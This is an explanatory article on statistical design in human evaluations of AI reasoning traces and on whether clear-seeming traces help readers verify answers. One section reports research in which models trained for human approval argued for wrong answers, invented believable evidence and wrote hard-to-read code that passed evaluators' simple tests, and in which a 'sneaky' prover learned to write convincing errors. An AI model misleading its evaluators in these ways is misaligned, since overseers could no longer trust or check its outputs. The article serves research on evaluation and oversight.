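The same problem occurs with other kinds of judgement. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used a dataset in which 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They resampled these judgements to simulate a comparison between two models, one of which had 30% of its responses randomly altered. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for each conversation and 0.045 when it kept the same raters.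 In a second dataset, where the same people judged batches of 20 comments, keeping track of the batches raised the number of ratings needed for significance from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures.

### Problems are a sample too

Averaging by rater accounts for the different people another study would recruit, but not for the different problems it would use. Suppose source A happens to state its formula for the five problems in a study but usually omits it elsewhere. A thousand raters could establish that A is clearer on those five problems, but their ratings would still provide little evidence about other problems.

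The psychologist Herbert Clark made this point in 1973 about experiments on language. Researchers tested whether their results would hold for other people but not whether they would hold for other words, an error Clark called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Judd, Westfall and Kenny showed in 2012 that social psychologists were making the same mistake with stimuli such as photographs of faces.

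To see how much problems matter, split the difference between a rater's two scores for the same problem into parts:

dᵣₚ = δ + aᵣ + bₚ + eᵣₚ

Here δ is the average difference across all raters and problems, which is what the study wants to know. The term aᵣ is how much more rater r favors source A than the average rater does, bₚ is how much more problem p favors A than the average problem does, and eᵣₚ is everything else. If R raters all judge the same P problems, the average difference has this variance:

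variance = σₐ²/R + σ_b²/P + σₑ²/(R·P)

Adding raters reduces the first and third terms but not the second. For example, suppose raters' preferences have a variance of 0.2, differences between problems also have a variance of 0.2, and the remaining variance is 0.6.

| Design | Differences | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 15 raters, all judging the same 5 problems | 75 | 0.25 |
| 15 raters, each judging 5 problems from a shared set of 10 | 75 | 0.20 |
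| 15 raters, each judging 5 problems of their own | 75 | 0.15 |
| 150 raters, all judging the same 5 problems | 750 | 0.21 |
| What a test assumes if it ignores raters and problems | 75 | 0.12 |

The study with 150 raters is less precise than the one in which 15 raters each judge different problems, even though it has ten times as many raters. The second row resembles the main study's design, if the "examples" in that study were problems. Ten problems is few even for this field, since only 10 of the 95 evaluations in Steen and Markert's survey used fewer than 20 documents.

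Steen and Markert found the same advantage for separate problems in simulations fitted to their own ratings. For a fixed number of judgements, giving each rater different documents always gave more statistical power than having several raters judge the same ones. They therefore advise against collecting repeated judgements of the same summary when comparing systems.

Pandita and colleagues recommend the opposite, more raters per item, but several of their measures concern how well a model reproduces the whole range of human responses to an item, which a few responses can't show. Adding problems is better for finding out which source writes clearer traces on average. Raters should still see all the competing traces for each problem they judge, because that keeps the pairs strict.

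### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates all of these parts at once. "Fixed" effects are the quantities of interest, here the differences between sources. "Random" effects describe raters and problems as samples from larger populations. The model Steen and Markert used for their ratings applies equally well to traces. It is a version of the ordinal regression described earlier, and for a single rating it looks like this:

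logit P(score ≤ c) = μ_c − (βₛ + uᵣ + uᵣₛ + vₚ + vₚₛ)

The logit of a probability P is ln(P/(1 − P)), and μ_c is the threshold between score c and the next score up. The fixed effect βₛ is how clear source s is on average. Of the random effects, uᵣ is how generous rater r is overall, and uᵣₛ is how much that rater particularly likes source s. The term vₚ is how clear traces for problem p tend to be, and vₚₛ is how much better or worse source s does on that problem than on other problems.

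It is easy to leave out uᵣₛ and vₚₛ by mistake, because a model with only uᵣ and vₚ appears to account for raters and problems. Strict pairing cancels those two terms, however. A rater's differences resemble each other because of the particular preferences, and a model without them treats 75 differences as 75 independent pieces of evidence about the sources.

A model like this can handle raters who judged different numbers of problems better than simple averaging can. But it needs a fair amount of data, and 15 raters and ten problems would give only rough estimates of the variances. In a study that small, the researcher could instead run two simpler tests, one on the raters' average differences and one on the problems'. A result that fails either test is unlikely to hold up with new people and new problems. Passing both is encouraging but not conclusive, because each test leaves out the variation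 that the other covers.

### Twenty-four tests

Comparing four sources in pairs on four criteria takes 24 tests, because four sources make six pairs. If the sources didn't differ, each test would have a 5% chance of a false positive, so the expected number of false positives would be 1.2. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. The real chance is lower because the four criteria gave similar results.

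The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 24 tests the threshold becomes 0.05/24, or 0.0021, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5% however the tests are related. Holm's method gives the same protection and rejects at least as many null hypotheses. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/24, the next smallest with 0.05/23 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

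In Pal and colleagues' appendix table, 22 of the 24 results have p-values below 0.001, so they would easily pass the corrected threshold. But the correction accounts only for the number of tests and doesn't fix p-values calculated from the wrong number of observations. With an effective sample of 46 pairs, as above, the gap of 0.41 points would have a p-value of about 0.07. The smallest gap between a leading source and a lower-rated one on the three rating items is 0.84 points, which would still pass the corrected threshold.

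Running fewer tests is often better than correcting for many. A researcher who names one criterion in advance as the main one has only six tests to correct for. The four criteria agreed so closely in this study that relying on one would have lost little information.

### What eight raters can show

In *R2IF*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to call software tools, rewarding both the correct call and reasoning that supports the call. To check whether the reasoning had become easier to interpret, they had eight people assess five tasks, using the four dimensions from the study by Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati. The table shows the average score for their method, R2IF, and its lead in scale points over each of the three methods they compared it with.

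| Dimension | R2IF average | Lead over untrained model | Lead over binary reward | Lead over ToolRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 4.85 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.83 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Interpretability | 4.80 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Faithfulness | 4.78 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Cheng and colleagues report that all 12 comparisons between R2IF and the other methods are significant at p < 0.05. They don't state which test they used, what they counted as an observation, or whether they corrected for multiple tests.

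Averaging by rater would have left eight differences, and the smallest two-sided p-value the exact signed-rank test can give for eight differences is 2/2⁸, or 0.0078. The test gives this value if all eight raters prefer R2IF, whether by a tenth of a point or by four points. The Bonferroni threshold for 12 tests is 0.0042, so no result could have passed. With a ninth rater, the smallest p-value would have been 0.0039, so a unanimous preference would have passed.

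The number of tasks is a tighter limit. With five tasks, the same test on each task's average difference can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so it could not reach significance even without a correction. With the main study's ten problems, the smallest possible p-value is 0.00195, just under the threshold of 0.0021 for 24 tests, but reaching it would require one source to win on all ten.

R2IF's lead is still unlikely to be due to chance. If each average comes from 40 ratings, a mean of 4.85 requires at least 34 of them to be 5s, and the other methods averaged about 2 points lower. A t-test on the eight raters' average differences takes the size of the gaps into account, so it would probably have remained significant after the correction. It is much less certain that the lead would be as large on other tasks.

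### How many raters a study needs

The power of a study is the chance that it finds a significant difference when there really is one of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a paired t-test on raters' average differences, the number of raters needed is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V/δ² + 2

where δ is the true gap and V is the variance of the raters' average differences. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The extra two raters make up for having to estimate the variance.

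If each rater judges five problems of their own, the variances from the earlier example give a rater's average difference a variance of 0.2 + (0.2 + 0.6)/5 = 0.36. To detect a gap of 0.41 points, the study needs 7.85 × 0.36/0.168 + 2, or about 19 raters. A stricter significance level raises the number, and a smaller gap raises it much more.

| True gap | Raters needed at the 0.05 level | Raters needed at the 0.0021 level |
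|---|---|---|
| 0.41 points | 19 | 38 |
| 0.2 points | 73 | 143 |

If each rater judges more problems, the study needs fewer raters, but only up to a point. To detect the 0.41-point gap at the 0.05 level, it needs about 49 raters if each judges one problem, 19 if each judges five and 14 if each judges twenty. Because people differ in what they like, it would need at least about a dozen raters no matter how many problems each one judged.

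If all the raters share ten problems, the standard error can't fall below √(0.2/10), or 0.14, however many people take part. A study like that would have less than a 30% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.2 points.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule for direct choices between two traces. If a share p of raters who have a preference choose trace A, 90% power requires about 2.63/(p − 0.5)² choices. A 60–40 split requires 263 choices and a 56–44 split requires 731. The rule assumes that choices are independent. If each rater made five choices, with a correlation of 0.3 between them, the design effect would be 2.2 and the 60–40 split would require about 580 choices.

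Lee applied the rule to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Of the model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, 17.6% split 60–40 or closer. Lee says these pairs need at least 500 votes each, but by the paper's own formula, only splits closer than about 57–43 need that many. Either way, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that two models are equally good.

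Human evaluations in language research have long lacked statistical power. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined 117 rating-scale comparisons from 41 papers at one conference. The most common design had three raters and 100 texts. In simulations that allowed for differences between raters and between texts, this design was usually underpowered unless the true gap was at least a fifth of the scale's range (0.8 points on a five-point scale). Even when ratings varied little, detecting a gap of 0.2 points took at least ten ratings per text. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, better models make the problem worse because good texts differ less often and more subtly.

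When a rating study has a complicated design, simulation is a better way to estimate its power than a formula. The researcher fits a mixed-effects model to pilot data, uses it to generate many sets of artificial ratings, and counts how often the planned test finds the difference. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) did this for a study in which people judged labels for a model's internal concepts, and estimated power above 0.99 with about 20 fully rated concepts. However, the simulation used the difference the study had just observed, and Steen and Markert warn that power calculated this way is probably too high. It is safer to use the smallest difference that would matter in practice, chosen before collecting the data.

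Low power also distorts significant results. If the true gap is 0.2 points and the standard error is 0.2, as in the design with ten shared problems, a study will find a significant difference only if chance pushes the observed gap to about 0.4 or more in either direction. Every significant result would then be at least twice the true size, and a few would favor the wrong source.

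## Whether well-rated reasoning is correct reasoning

A study with enough raters and problems can show that source A's traces reliably score higher for clarity than source B's. A hospital choosing between them would still need to know whether A's answers are more often right, and whether its doctors would notice the wrong ones. The orderly LDL trace from the opening example would raise A's clarity score even though it gives a doctor the wrong number.

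It is easy to run three questions together here:

- Do readers rate correct reasoning higher than flawed reasoning?
- Do formats with high ratings help readers catch errors?
- Does the format that readers prefer get the best ratings, or help them catch the most errors?

Answering the last two requires a measure of verification performance, which is how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones or find the faulty step. The detection rate is the share of flawed traces that readers flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound traces that they flag. Neither means much alone, because a reader who flags everything detects every error. Balanced accuracy combines them:

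balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

On this measure, a reader who flags everything or nothing scores 50%, and one who makes no mistakes scores 100%. Localization accuracy is how often readers pick out the step that contains the error.

### Trust in sound and flawed reasoning

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested the first question on 68 people, using simple factual questions such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Participants saw the model's answer ("no" for Miami) with a step-by-step justification. The researchers prepared two versions of similar length for each justification, one sound and one with a planted flaw. The flawed Miami version puts the city in California, then says it lies on the Atlantic.

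Participants rated the information's trustworthiness 4.09 out of 5 on average when the justification was sound and 3.81 when it was flawed. They accepted the answer in 94% of cases with a sound justification and 86% with a flawed one. Both differences were significant, but 0.28 points is a small drop for errors as blatant as placing Miami in California.

One likely reason is that the answer was right in both versions, at least in the published example. If it was right in every example, participants who noticed a flawed justification and rejected the answer because of it were rejecting a correct answer. Sun and colleagues also asked whether each justification seemed correct. The responses would have shown how many people noticed the flaws, but the published results don't include them.

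The tone of the justification affected trust about as much as its content did. Some versions ended with a confident sentence, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", some with a hesitant one, and some with neither. Average trust was 4.14 with the confident sentence, 3.97 with neither and 3.75 with the hesitant one. Replacing the hesitant sentence with the confident one raised trust more than correcting the reasoning did, although adding either sentence alone had a smaller effect.

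The study also varied whether the justification appeared at once, after a delay or on request, and found no significant difference. This result is weak because each participant saw only one of the three displays, which left 22 or 23 people per group. A gap in trust had to be at least about 0.6 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Trust is also more closely related to correctness than clarity is, so the planted flaws would probably have lowered ratings even less on an item such as "the steps were clear".

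### Training for correct answers, and training for approval

Training a model to be more accurate can make its reasoning harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model on grade-school arithmetic problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model got more problems right, but its solutions became longer, included several ways of working each problem and ended up largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than they had judged the starting model's solutions.

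The researchers' remedy was a game between a large model that writes solutions (the prover) and a much smaller one that judges them (the verifier). Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions that provers wrote in earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns two roles by reinforcement learning. In the helpful role it has to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role it has to write incorrect ones that the verifier accepts.

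Let V be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's solutions to that problem in the same role. If V is positive, the prover's reward is V when the solution suits its role and −V when it doesn't. If V is zero or negative, the reward is −1. The helpful prover is therefore penalized for a correct solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average. Training on the sneaky solutions exposes the verifier to convincing errors, so it is less likely to give a solution a high score just for its confident style.

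After several rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the starting model's. The prover solved more problems than the starting model but fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The contractors also seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors from round to round, but the researchers describe the pilot study behind that result as potentially flawed.

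The study measured clarity by the contractors' accuracy rather than by ratings. Developers more often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for people's approval or for a second model's prediction of it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after this training. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program.

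| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward specific to the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. On the passage questions, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Approval of the programs also rose, even though the incorrect ones became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Because the code was hard to read, evaluators relied on running a few simple tests, which the programs passed.

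Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's error rate on the two models with a paired t-test, which makes the evaluator the unit of analysis. The p-values were 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, so these models would probably mislead other evaluators too. The tests can't show that another training run would produce equally misleading models, because the evaluators saw only one trained model per setting.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original paper's code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They repeated one experiment with these problems corrected and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The evaluators' judgements still show that one set of wrong outputs can be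 far more convincing than another, but they are poor evidence that ordinary training produces the more convincing kind.

### Six formats and fifty readers

The most direct test of whether people prefer the formats that help them is Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, from September. They used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to write traces in six formats:

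- **Plain steps:** the model reasons in sequence after the prompt "Let's think step by step".
- **Plan-and-Solve:** it writes a plan, then carries it out.
- **Least-to-Most:** it splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order.
- **Buffer of Thoughts:** it applies a general template drawn from earlier problems.
- **Self-Consistency:** it reasons several times and takes the most common answer.
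- **Direct answer:** it answers without a prompt to reason.

The problems covered arithmetic, logic and factual questions that depend on more than one source. The researchers kept 27 problems for which all six formats led to the correct answer, so that no format had an advantage in accuracy. They then planted a single error in traces for nine of these problems.

Fifty students each worked on three problems from one subject area and saw every problem in all six formats. They answered questions about the structure of the reasoning on one problem, looked for errors on another, and rated trust and ease of understanding on the third. At the end, they chose the format they had found "most helpful for evaluating AI-generated outputs", though five saw no difference.

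| Format | Votes | Ease, 1 to 5 | Errors noticed | Faulty step found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | 13 (26%) | 3.62 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Plain steps | 11 (22%) | 4.12 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Least-to-Most | 11 (22%) | 3.28 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 7 (14%) | 3.08 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |
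| Direct answer | 3 (6%) | 3.66 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Self-Consistency | 0 | 3.61 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |

Self-Consistency has more trials because participants judged each of its lines of reasoning separately. "Errors noticed" and "false alarms" both count answers of "I cannot determine".

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer planned and decomposed reasoning but are better at verifying plain reasoning. The evidence for the preference is weak. Plan-and-Solve received only two more votes than plain reasoning, and if 24 people chose between two formats by tossing a coin, they would split at least that unevenly 84% of the time. A safer conclusion is that plain reasoning was not the clear favorite, even though it did best on the error task.

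The localization gap is much larger. The published percentages leave out participants who missed the error or couldn't say where it was. Counting them as failures gives 21 of 24 (88%) for plain steps and 12 of 24 (50%) for Plan-and-Solve. But participants noticed that something was wrong almost equally often in all six formats, with balanced accuracy between 86% and 92%. Noticing may have been easy because participants saw the same problem six times, so a trace with an unusual answer would have stood out.

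The ease ratings matched performance better than the vote did, at least for the top-rated format. Participants found plain steps the easiest to understand and were also best at locating errors in them. Least-to-Most was an exception. It ranked fifth of six for ease, but participants located its errors 90.5% of the time. Its small questions may be tedious to read but may also make it obvious which one has the wrong answer.

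More specific questions about preference were also more informative than the general one. When asked which format made it easiest to find where the reasoning went wrong, 13 participants chose Least-to-Most, 10 chose plain steps and only 5 chose Plan-and-Solve. The two most popular choices were also the formats with the best localization. But 16 participants said Plan-and-Solve made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, and only 4 said so of plain steps. The students seem to have known which formats helped them find mistakes, but an overall vote mixes that knowledge with how confident each format made them feel.

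The small number of trials limits all these comparisons. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, gives a p-value of about 0.42 for the difference between 2 and 5 false alarms out of 26 each. It gives about 0.004 for the localization gap, but it treats the responses as independent. The responses to flawed Plan-and-Solve traces came from only six traces, each read by about four people, because the researchers planted errors for the factual questions only in Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts traces.

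If two or three of those traces had an error that could reasonably belong to more than one step, they could account for most of the misses. Plan-and-Solve is prone to this because a mistake in the plan reappears when the model carries it out. This explanation fits the odd result that none of the 12 people who found the intended step in a Plan-and-Solve trace chose the error type the researchers had assigned to it. With plain steps, 10 of 21 did.

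The uneven planting also affects the false-alarm rate for Least-to-Most. Its sound traces came from a different mix of subjects than those for plain steps, so differences in the questions may partly explain the gap between 20.8% and 7.7%.

### Easier to use, but no easier to check

Planted errors may not resemble the ones models make. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) instead used real mistakes by Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. The study compared ordinary traces with structured ones, in which every step states its goal, premises and result. Readers of structured traces could click a step to highlight the earlier steps it depended on.

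In a between-groups design, each participant judged four solutions to arithmetic word problems, two right and two wrong, and could correct the model when they thought it had made a mistake. The study recruited 122 people and kept 80 after excluding those who failed attention checks or repeatedly copied text from the problems or answers.

| Measure | Structured traces | Ordinary traces |
|---|---|---|
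| Ease of use, 1 to 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, 1 to 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust, 1 to 7 | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Judgement accuracy | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Correction likelihood | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The differences in ease and usefulness were significant, and those in trust, accuracy and correction were not. However, Schröppel used one-sided tests for the ratings and two-sided tests for the behavior. A one-sided test looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value when the result goes in that direction. Recalculating from the published U values gives two-sided p-values of about 0.04 for ease and 0.09 for usefulness, so only ease would have been significant under the standard applied to behavior.

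The accuracy result doesn't show that the formats were equally good for checking solutions, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 percentage points worse with structured traces to 5 points better. Both groups also did poorly, since accepting every solution would have scored 0.50.

The sample sizes suggest that structure may have made wrong solutions harder to recognize. The correction measure covers only people who recognized at least one of the two wrong solutions, who were 13 of 37 readers of structured traces (35%) and 24 of 43 readers of ordinary ones (56%). A simple comparison of these proportions gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the difference could be due to chance, but it goes in the opposite direction from the ease ratings.

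Length is one possible cause, and Schröppel suggests it too. The structured responses averaged 1,089 tokens, including some markup that readers didn't see, while the ordinary ones averaged 345. Each structured step repeated the information needed to check it, which may have made single steps easier to follow but given readers much more to read overall.

### Interactive formats that did help

Better presentation can help readers verify reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 university students arithmetic solutions in one of four formats: ordinary text, highlighted text, lines of simple code, or a graph with arrows between the quantities. The last three also had a summary of the problem, a different color for each variable, and playback buttons for moving through the steps.

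| Format | Correct judgements | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats beat ordinary text on both accuracy measures after a Bonferroni correction, while the differences in time were not significant. The ratings mostly agreed with performance. Students who read ordinary text were the least satisfied, and students rated the graph highest for understanding the solution and identifying faulty steps. But interactive text got low ratings for both, even though its readers clearly outperformed readers of ordinary text.

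The study's main weakness is that nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any of the four groups. Because each student saw only one correct solution, the study also provides little evidence about how often students mark correct solutions wrong. The paper also reports the same test statistic, H(3) = 13.12, for accuracy, localization and time. Three different outcomes are very unlikely to produce identical values, so at least two of these are probably copying errors.

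The localization result is harder to dismiss because readers can't identify which of four to seven steps contains the error by marking everything as wrong. Readers of the graph found the error 19 percentage points more often. Zhou and colleagues also drew the solutions from a pool of 500, so a few odd traces couldn't have produced the gap. This makes the result stronger evidence about arithmetic problems than either study in which structure didn't help.

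### Why the studies point in different directions

The three studies changed different things when they changed the format.

| Study | What differed between formats | Wrong traces | Origin of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | prompt, wording and structure | about half | planted |
| Schröppel | prompt, wording, length and display | half | the model's own |
| Zhou and colleagues | mainly the display | nine in ten | planted |

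Zhou and colleagues had a model mark up the facts, steps and calculations in each solution. Every format used the same marked-up content, so readers of the graph and readers of the text had to check the same reasoning. In the other two studies, a different prompt produced each format, so the "structured" traces contained different sentences and often more of them. Good presentation may help readers while extra writing hinders them, which would explain why a graph helped and a longer, more explicit trace did not.

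The comparison formats differed too. Lim and colleagues divided every trace into numbered steps, including the plain ones, so the plain traces already had one of the features that might make an interactive format useful. The traces also had only about four short steps, so adding a plan could help little.

The same change in readers' behavior can also raise or lower their accuracy, depending on the share of wrong traces. If a format makes readers more suspicious but no better at telling right from wrong, they might flag 80% of all traces as wrong instead of 70%. Their accuracy would then rise from 66% to 74% if nine in ten traces are wrong, stay at 50% if half are wrong, and fall from 30% to 20% if all are right. Greater suspicion could explain some of the improvement in the interactive study and the extra false alarms with Plan-and-Solve, but not most of the gain in localization.

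Differences in the ratings also matter. Students in the interactive study each rated the one format they had used, with some items about understanding and finding errors, whereas participants in the six-format study voted for one overall winner. Those participants' answers to narrower questions tracked performance better than the vote did, which suggests that much of the apparent conflict comes from asking for a general preference. Schröppel's ease ratings don't fit this explanation, because the format that readers found easier gave them no measurable advantage.

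Chance could also explain part of the disagreement. Each of Schröppel's groups read only two wrong solutions, and the Plan-and-Solve result rests on six flawed traces. With so few, one mistake that is unusually hard to spot can make a format look worse than it is.

None of these studies used problems very similar to the medical ones in Pal and colleagues' user study. An adult can solve a school arithmetic problem without the trace and compare answers, but few programmers know the formula for LDL cholesterol. The traces were also short. An interactive graph might help much more with a very long trace, or it might become unreadable.

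A better test would show the same traces in different displays, using dozens of problems that readers can't easily solve themselves. Half of the traces would be wrong because of the model's own mistakes. Readers would rate the clarity of each trace, then say whether the answer is right and mark any faulty step. Researchers could compare ratings with readers' accuracy, trace by trace, to see whether people catch more errors in the traces they find clear or only feel more comfortable reading them.

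## Whether readers who feel they understood did understand

Readers may miss a faulty step because they never understood the reasoning in the trace, even if they reported high confidence.

### Three abilities and a question for each

A researcher might take a high confidence score to mean that readers can restate the reasoning, that they can predict the model's answer to a changed problem, or that they know how well they have done. Researchers can test each of these with its own question. The trace below, repeated from earlier, is a good test case because it uses a wrong formula for LDL.

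> LDL cholesterol equals total cholesterol, minus HDL cholesterol, minus one sixth of the triglycerides. One sixth of 385 is about 64. Subtracting 10 and 64 from 215 gives an LDL of 141 mg/dL.

| Ability | Test question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the reasoning | Without looking back, how did the model get from the patient's values to 141? | It subtracted the HDL and a sixth of the triglycerides from the total. |
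| Predicting the model (simulatability) | If the triglycerides were 300, what LDL would the model give? | 155 |
| Knowing how one has done (calibration) | How likely is it that your prediction is right, from 0% to 100%? | high if the prediction is right, low if it is wrong |

Restating is the easiest test, since a reader can repeat "one sixth of the triglycerides" from memory without being able to use it. Predicting the model's answer requires applying the rule. A sixth of 300 is 50, so the predicted answer is 215 − 10 − 50 = 155. The patient's true LDL would be 145, so a doctor who answers 145 knows the subject but hasn't followed this trace. If the trace had used the right formula, the same doctor could have predicted the answer without reading the trace. Researchers also have to run the model on the changed problem, because the model might divide by 5 this time.

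When a well-calibrated reader is 80% sure, they are right about 80% of the time, so measuring calibration takes many answers. Readers can be too confident overall, or no more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

Rating items can be mistaken for tests of what readers can do. For example, Bhambri and colleagues asked readers to rate whether they could anticipate a model's next steps, but did not ask them to predict any.

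### Why the feeling can mislead

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the best-known demonstration that people overrate their understanding. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers.
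3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain something than before. In data from two of the original studies, the drop was about half a standard deviation. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that it was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers found it in experts too. Graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics, so the healthcare researchers among Pal and colleagues' raters may also have overestimated their understanding.

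One explanation, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people asked whether they understand how something works may instead answer the easier question of whether they know what it does. Someone who knows that LDL is what remains after subtracting other kinds of cholesterol might feel that they understand the formula without knowing why it includes triglycerides.

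*Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered studies in which trying to explain one thing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. After explaining a zipper, for example, they reported knowing less about how snow forms. This challenges the usual account that ratings fall because explaining exposes gaps in a person's knowledge. A lower second rating may therefore reflect a general loss of confidence, and it can't replace checking what a person knows.

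Rozenblit and Keil's participants first rated their understanding without reading an explanation, whereas people who rate a trace have just read one. This may make them overestimate their understanding even more. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that learners are especially prone to do so when someone explains things to them.

Processing fluency, the feeling of ease or difficulty that accompanies mental work, is one possible reason readers feel they understood a text when they did not. People use this feeling to judge how much they have learned, and it is often a reasonable guide, since material that feels hard to process also tends to be harder to recall. But a text can feel easy because its sentences are short and its phrasing is familiar. The ensembles in Pal and colleagues' study favored predictable sentences and may have benefited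 from this.

### Ten logic problems and 559 people

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested whether traces help people solve problems and judge their own performance. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses before running it. Participants in the United States worked through ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In one problem, they had to choose which of five statements most nearly paralleled Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common.

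Everyone had an AI chat window beside the problem and had to use it at least once per problem. The researchers assigned each person to one of three formats:

- **Answer only** (187 people): the model gave its answer without any reasoning.
- **Full trace** (183 people): the model's whole trace appeared first, and a button then revealed the answer.
- **Summary** (189 people): a short summary of the reasoning appeared together with the answer.

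After each problem, participants rated their confidence in their own answer. After the tenth, they estimated how many they had got right. They also rated how much they trusted the AI and how interesting, exciting and novel it was to use (its "hedonic appeal").

| Measure | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
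| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust, 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Appeal, −3 to +3 | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

People who read full traces solved significantly fewer problems than people who read summarized traces or only the answer. Both kinds of trace raised trust and appeal compared with the answer alone. Overestimation was significantly greater with full traces than with answers only, and the summary group didn't differ significantly from either.

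Readers' estimates of their own scores hardly varied between groups, so those who saw full traces overestimated more only because they scored lower. Fernandes and colleagues write that traces inflated people's confidence in their own performance, but neither the estimates nor the confidence ratings for single problems differed significantly between formats. It is more accurate to say that people who read full traces did worse without noticing.

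Confidence was a poor guide to correctness in every group. When one right and one wrong answer from the same participant were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence rating only 56% to 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. Estimated and actual scores were almost uncorrelated (0.07 to 0.10), but a score on ten problems depends so heavily on luck that even participants who knew their own ability well could not have predicted theirs closely. If everyone had a 60% chance of getting each problem right, scores would have a standard deviation of 1.55, and the largest standard deviation observed in any group was 1.46.

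Participants who said they did more to plan, monitor and evaluate their thinking overestimated their scores slightly more (r = 0.18).

### Two models behind three formats

The full traces came from GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models in Pal and colleagues' study. The other two groups used OpenAI's GPT-5, which shows only summaries of its reasoning. The lower scores with full traces could therefore be due to the model rather than the format.

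To reduce this risk, Fernandes and colleagues selected ten problems, of which each model got five right. This rules out the simplest explanation, that one group's assistant gave worse answers. But two models with the same score can still differ in how convincingly they argue for a wrong answer and in how they respond to a challenge, and participants could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked. Fernandes and colleagues suggest comparing a single model's full traces with summaries of those traces.

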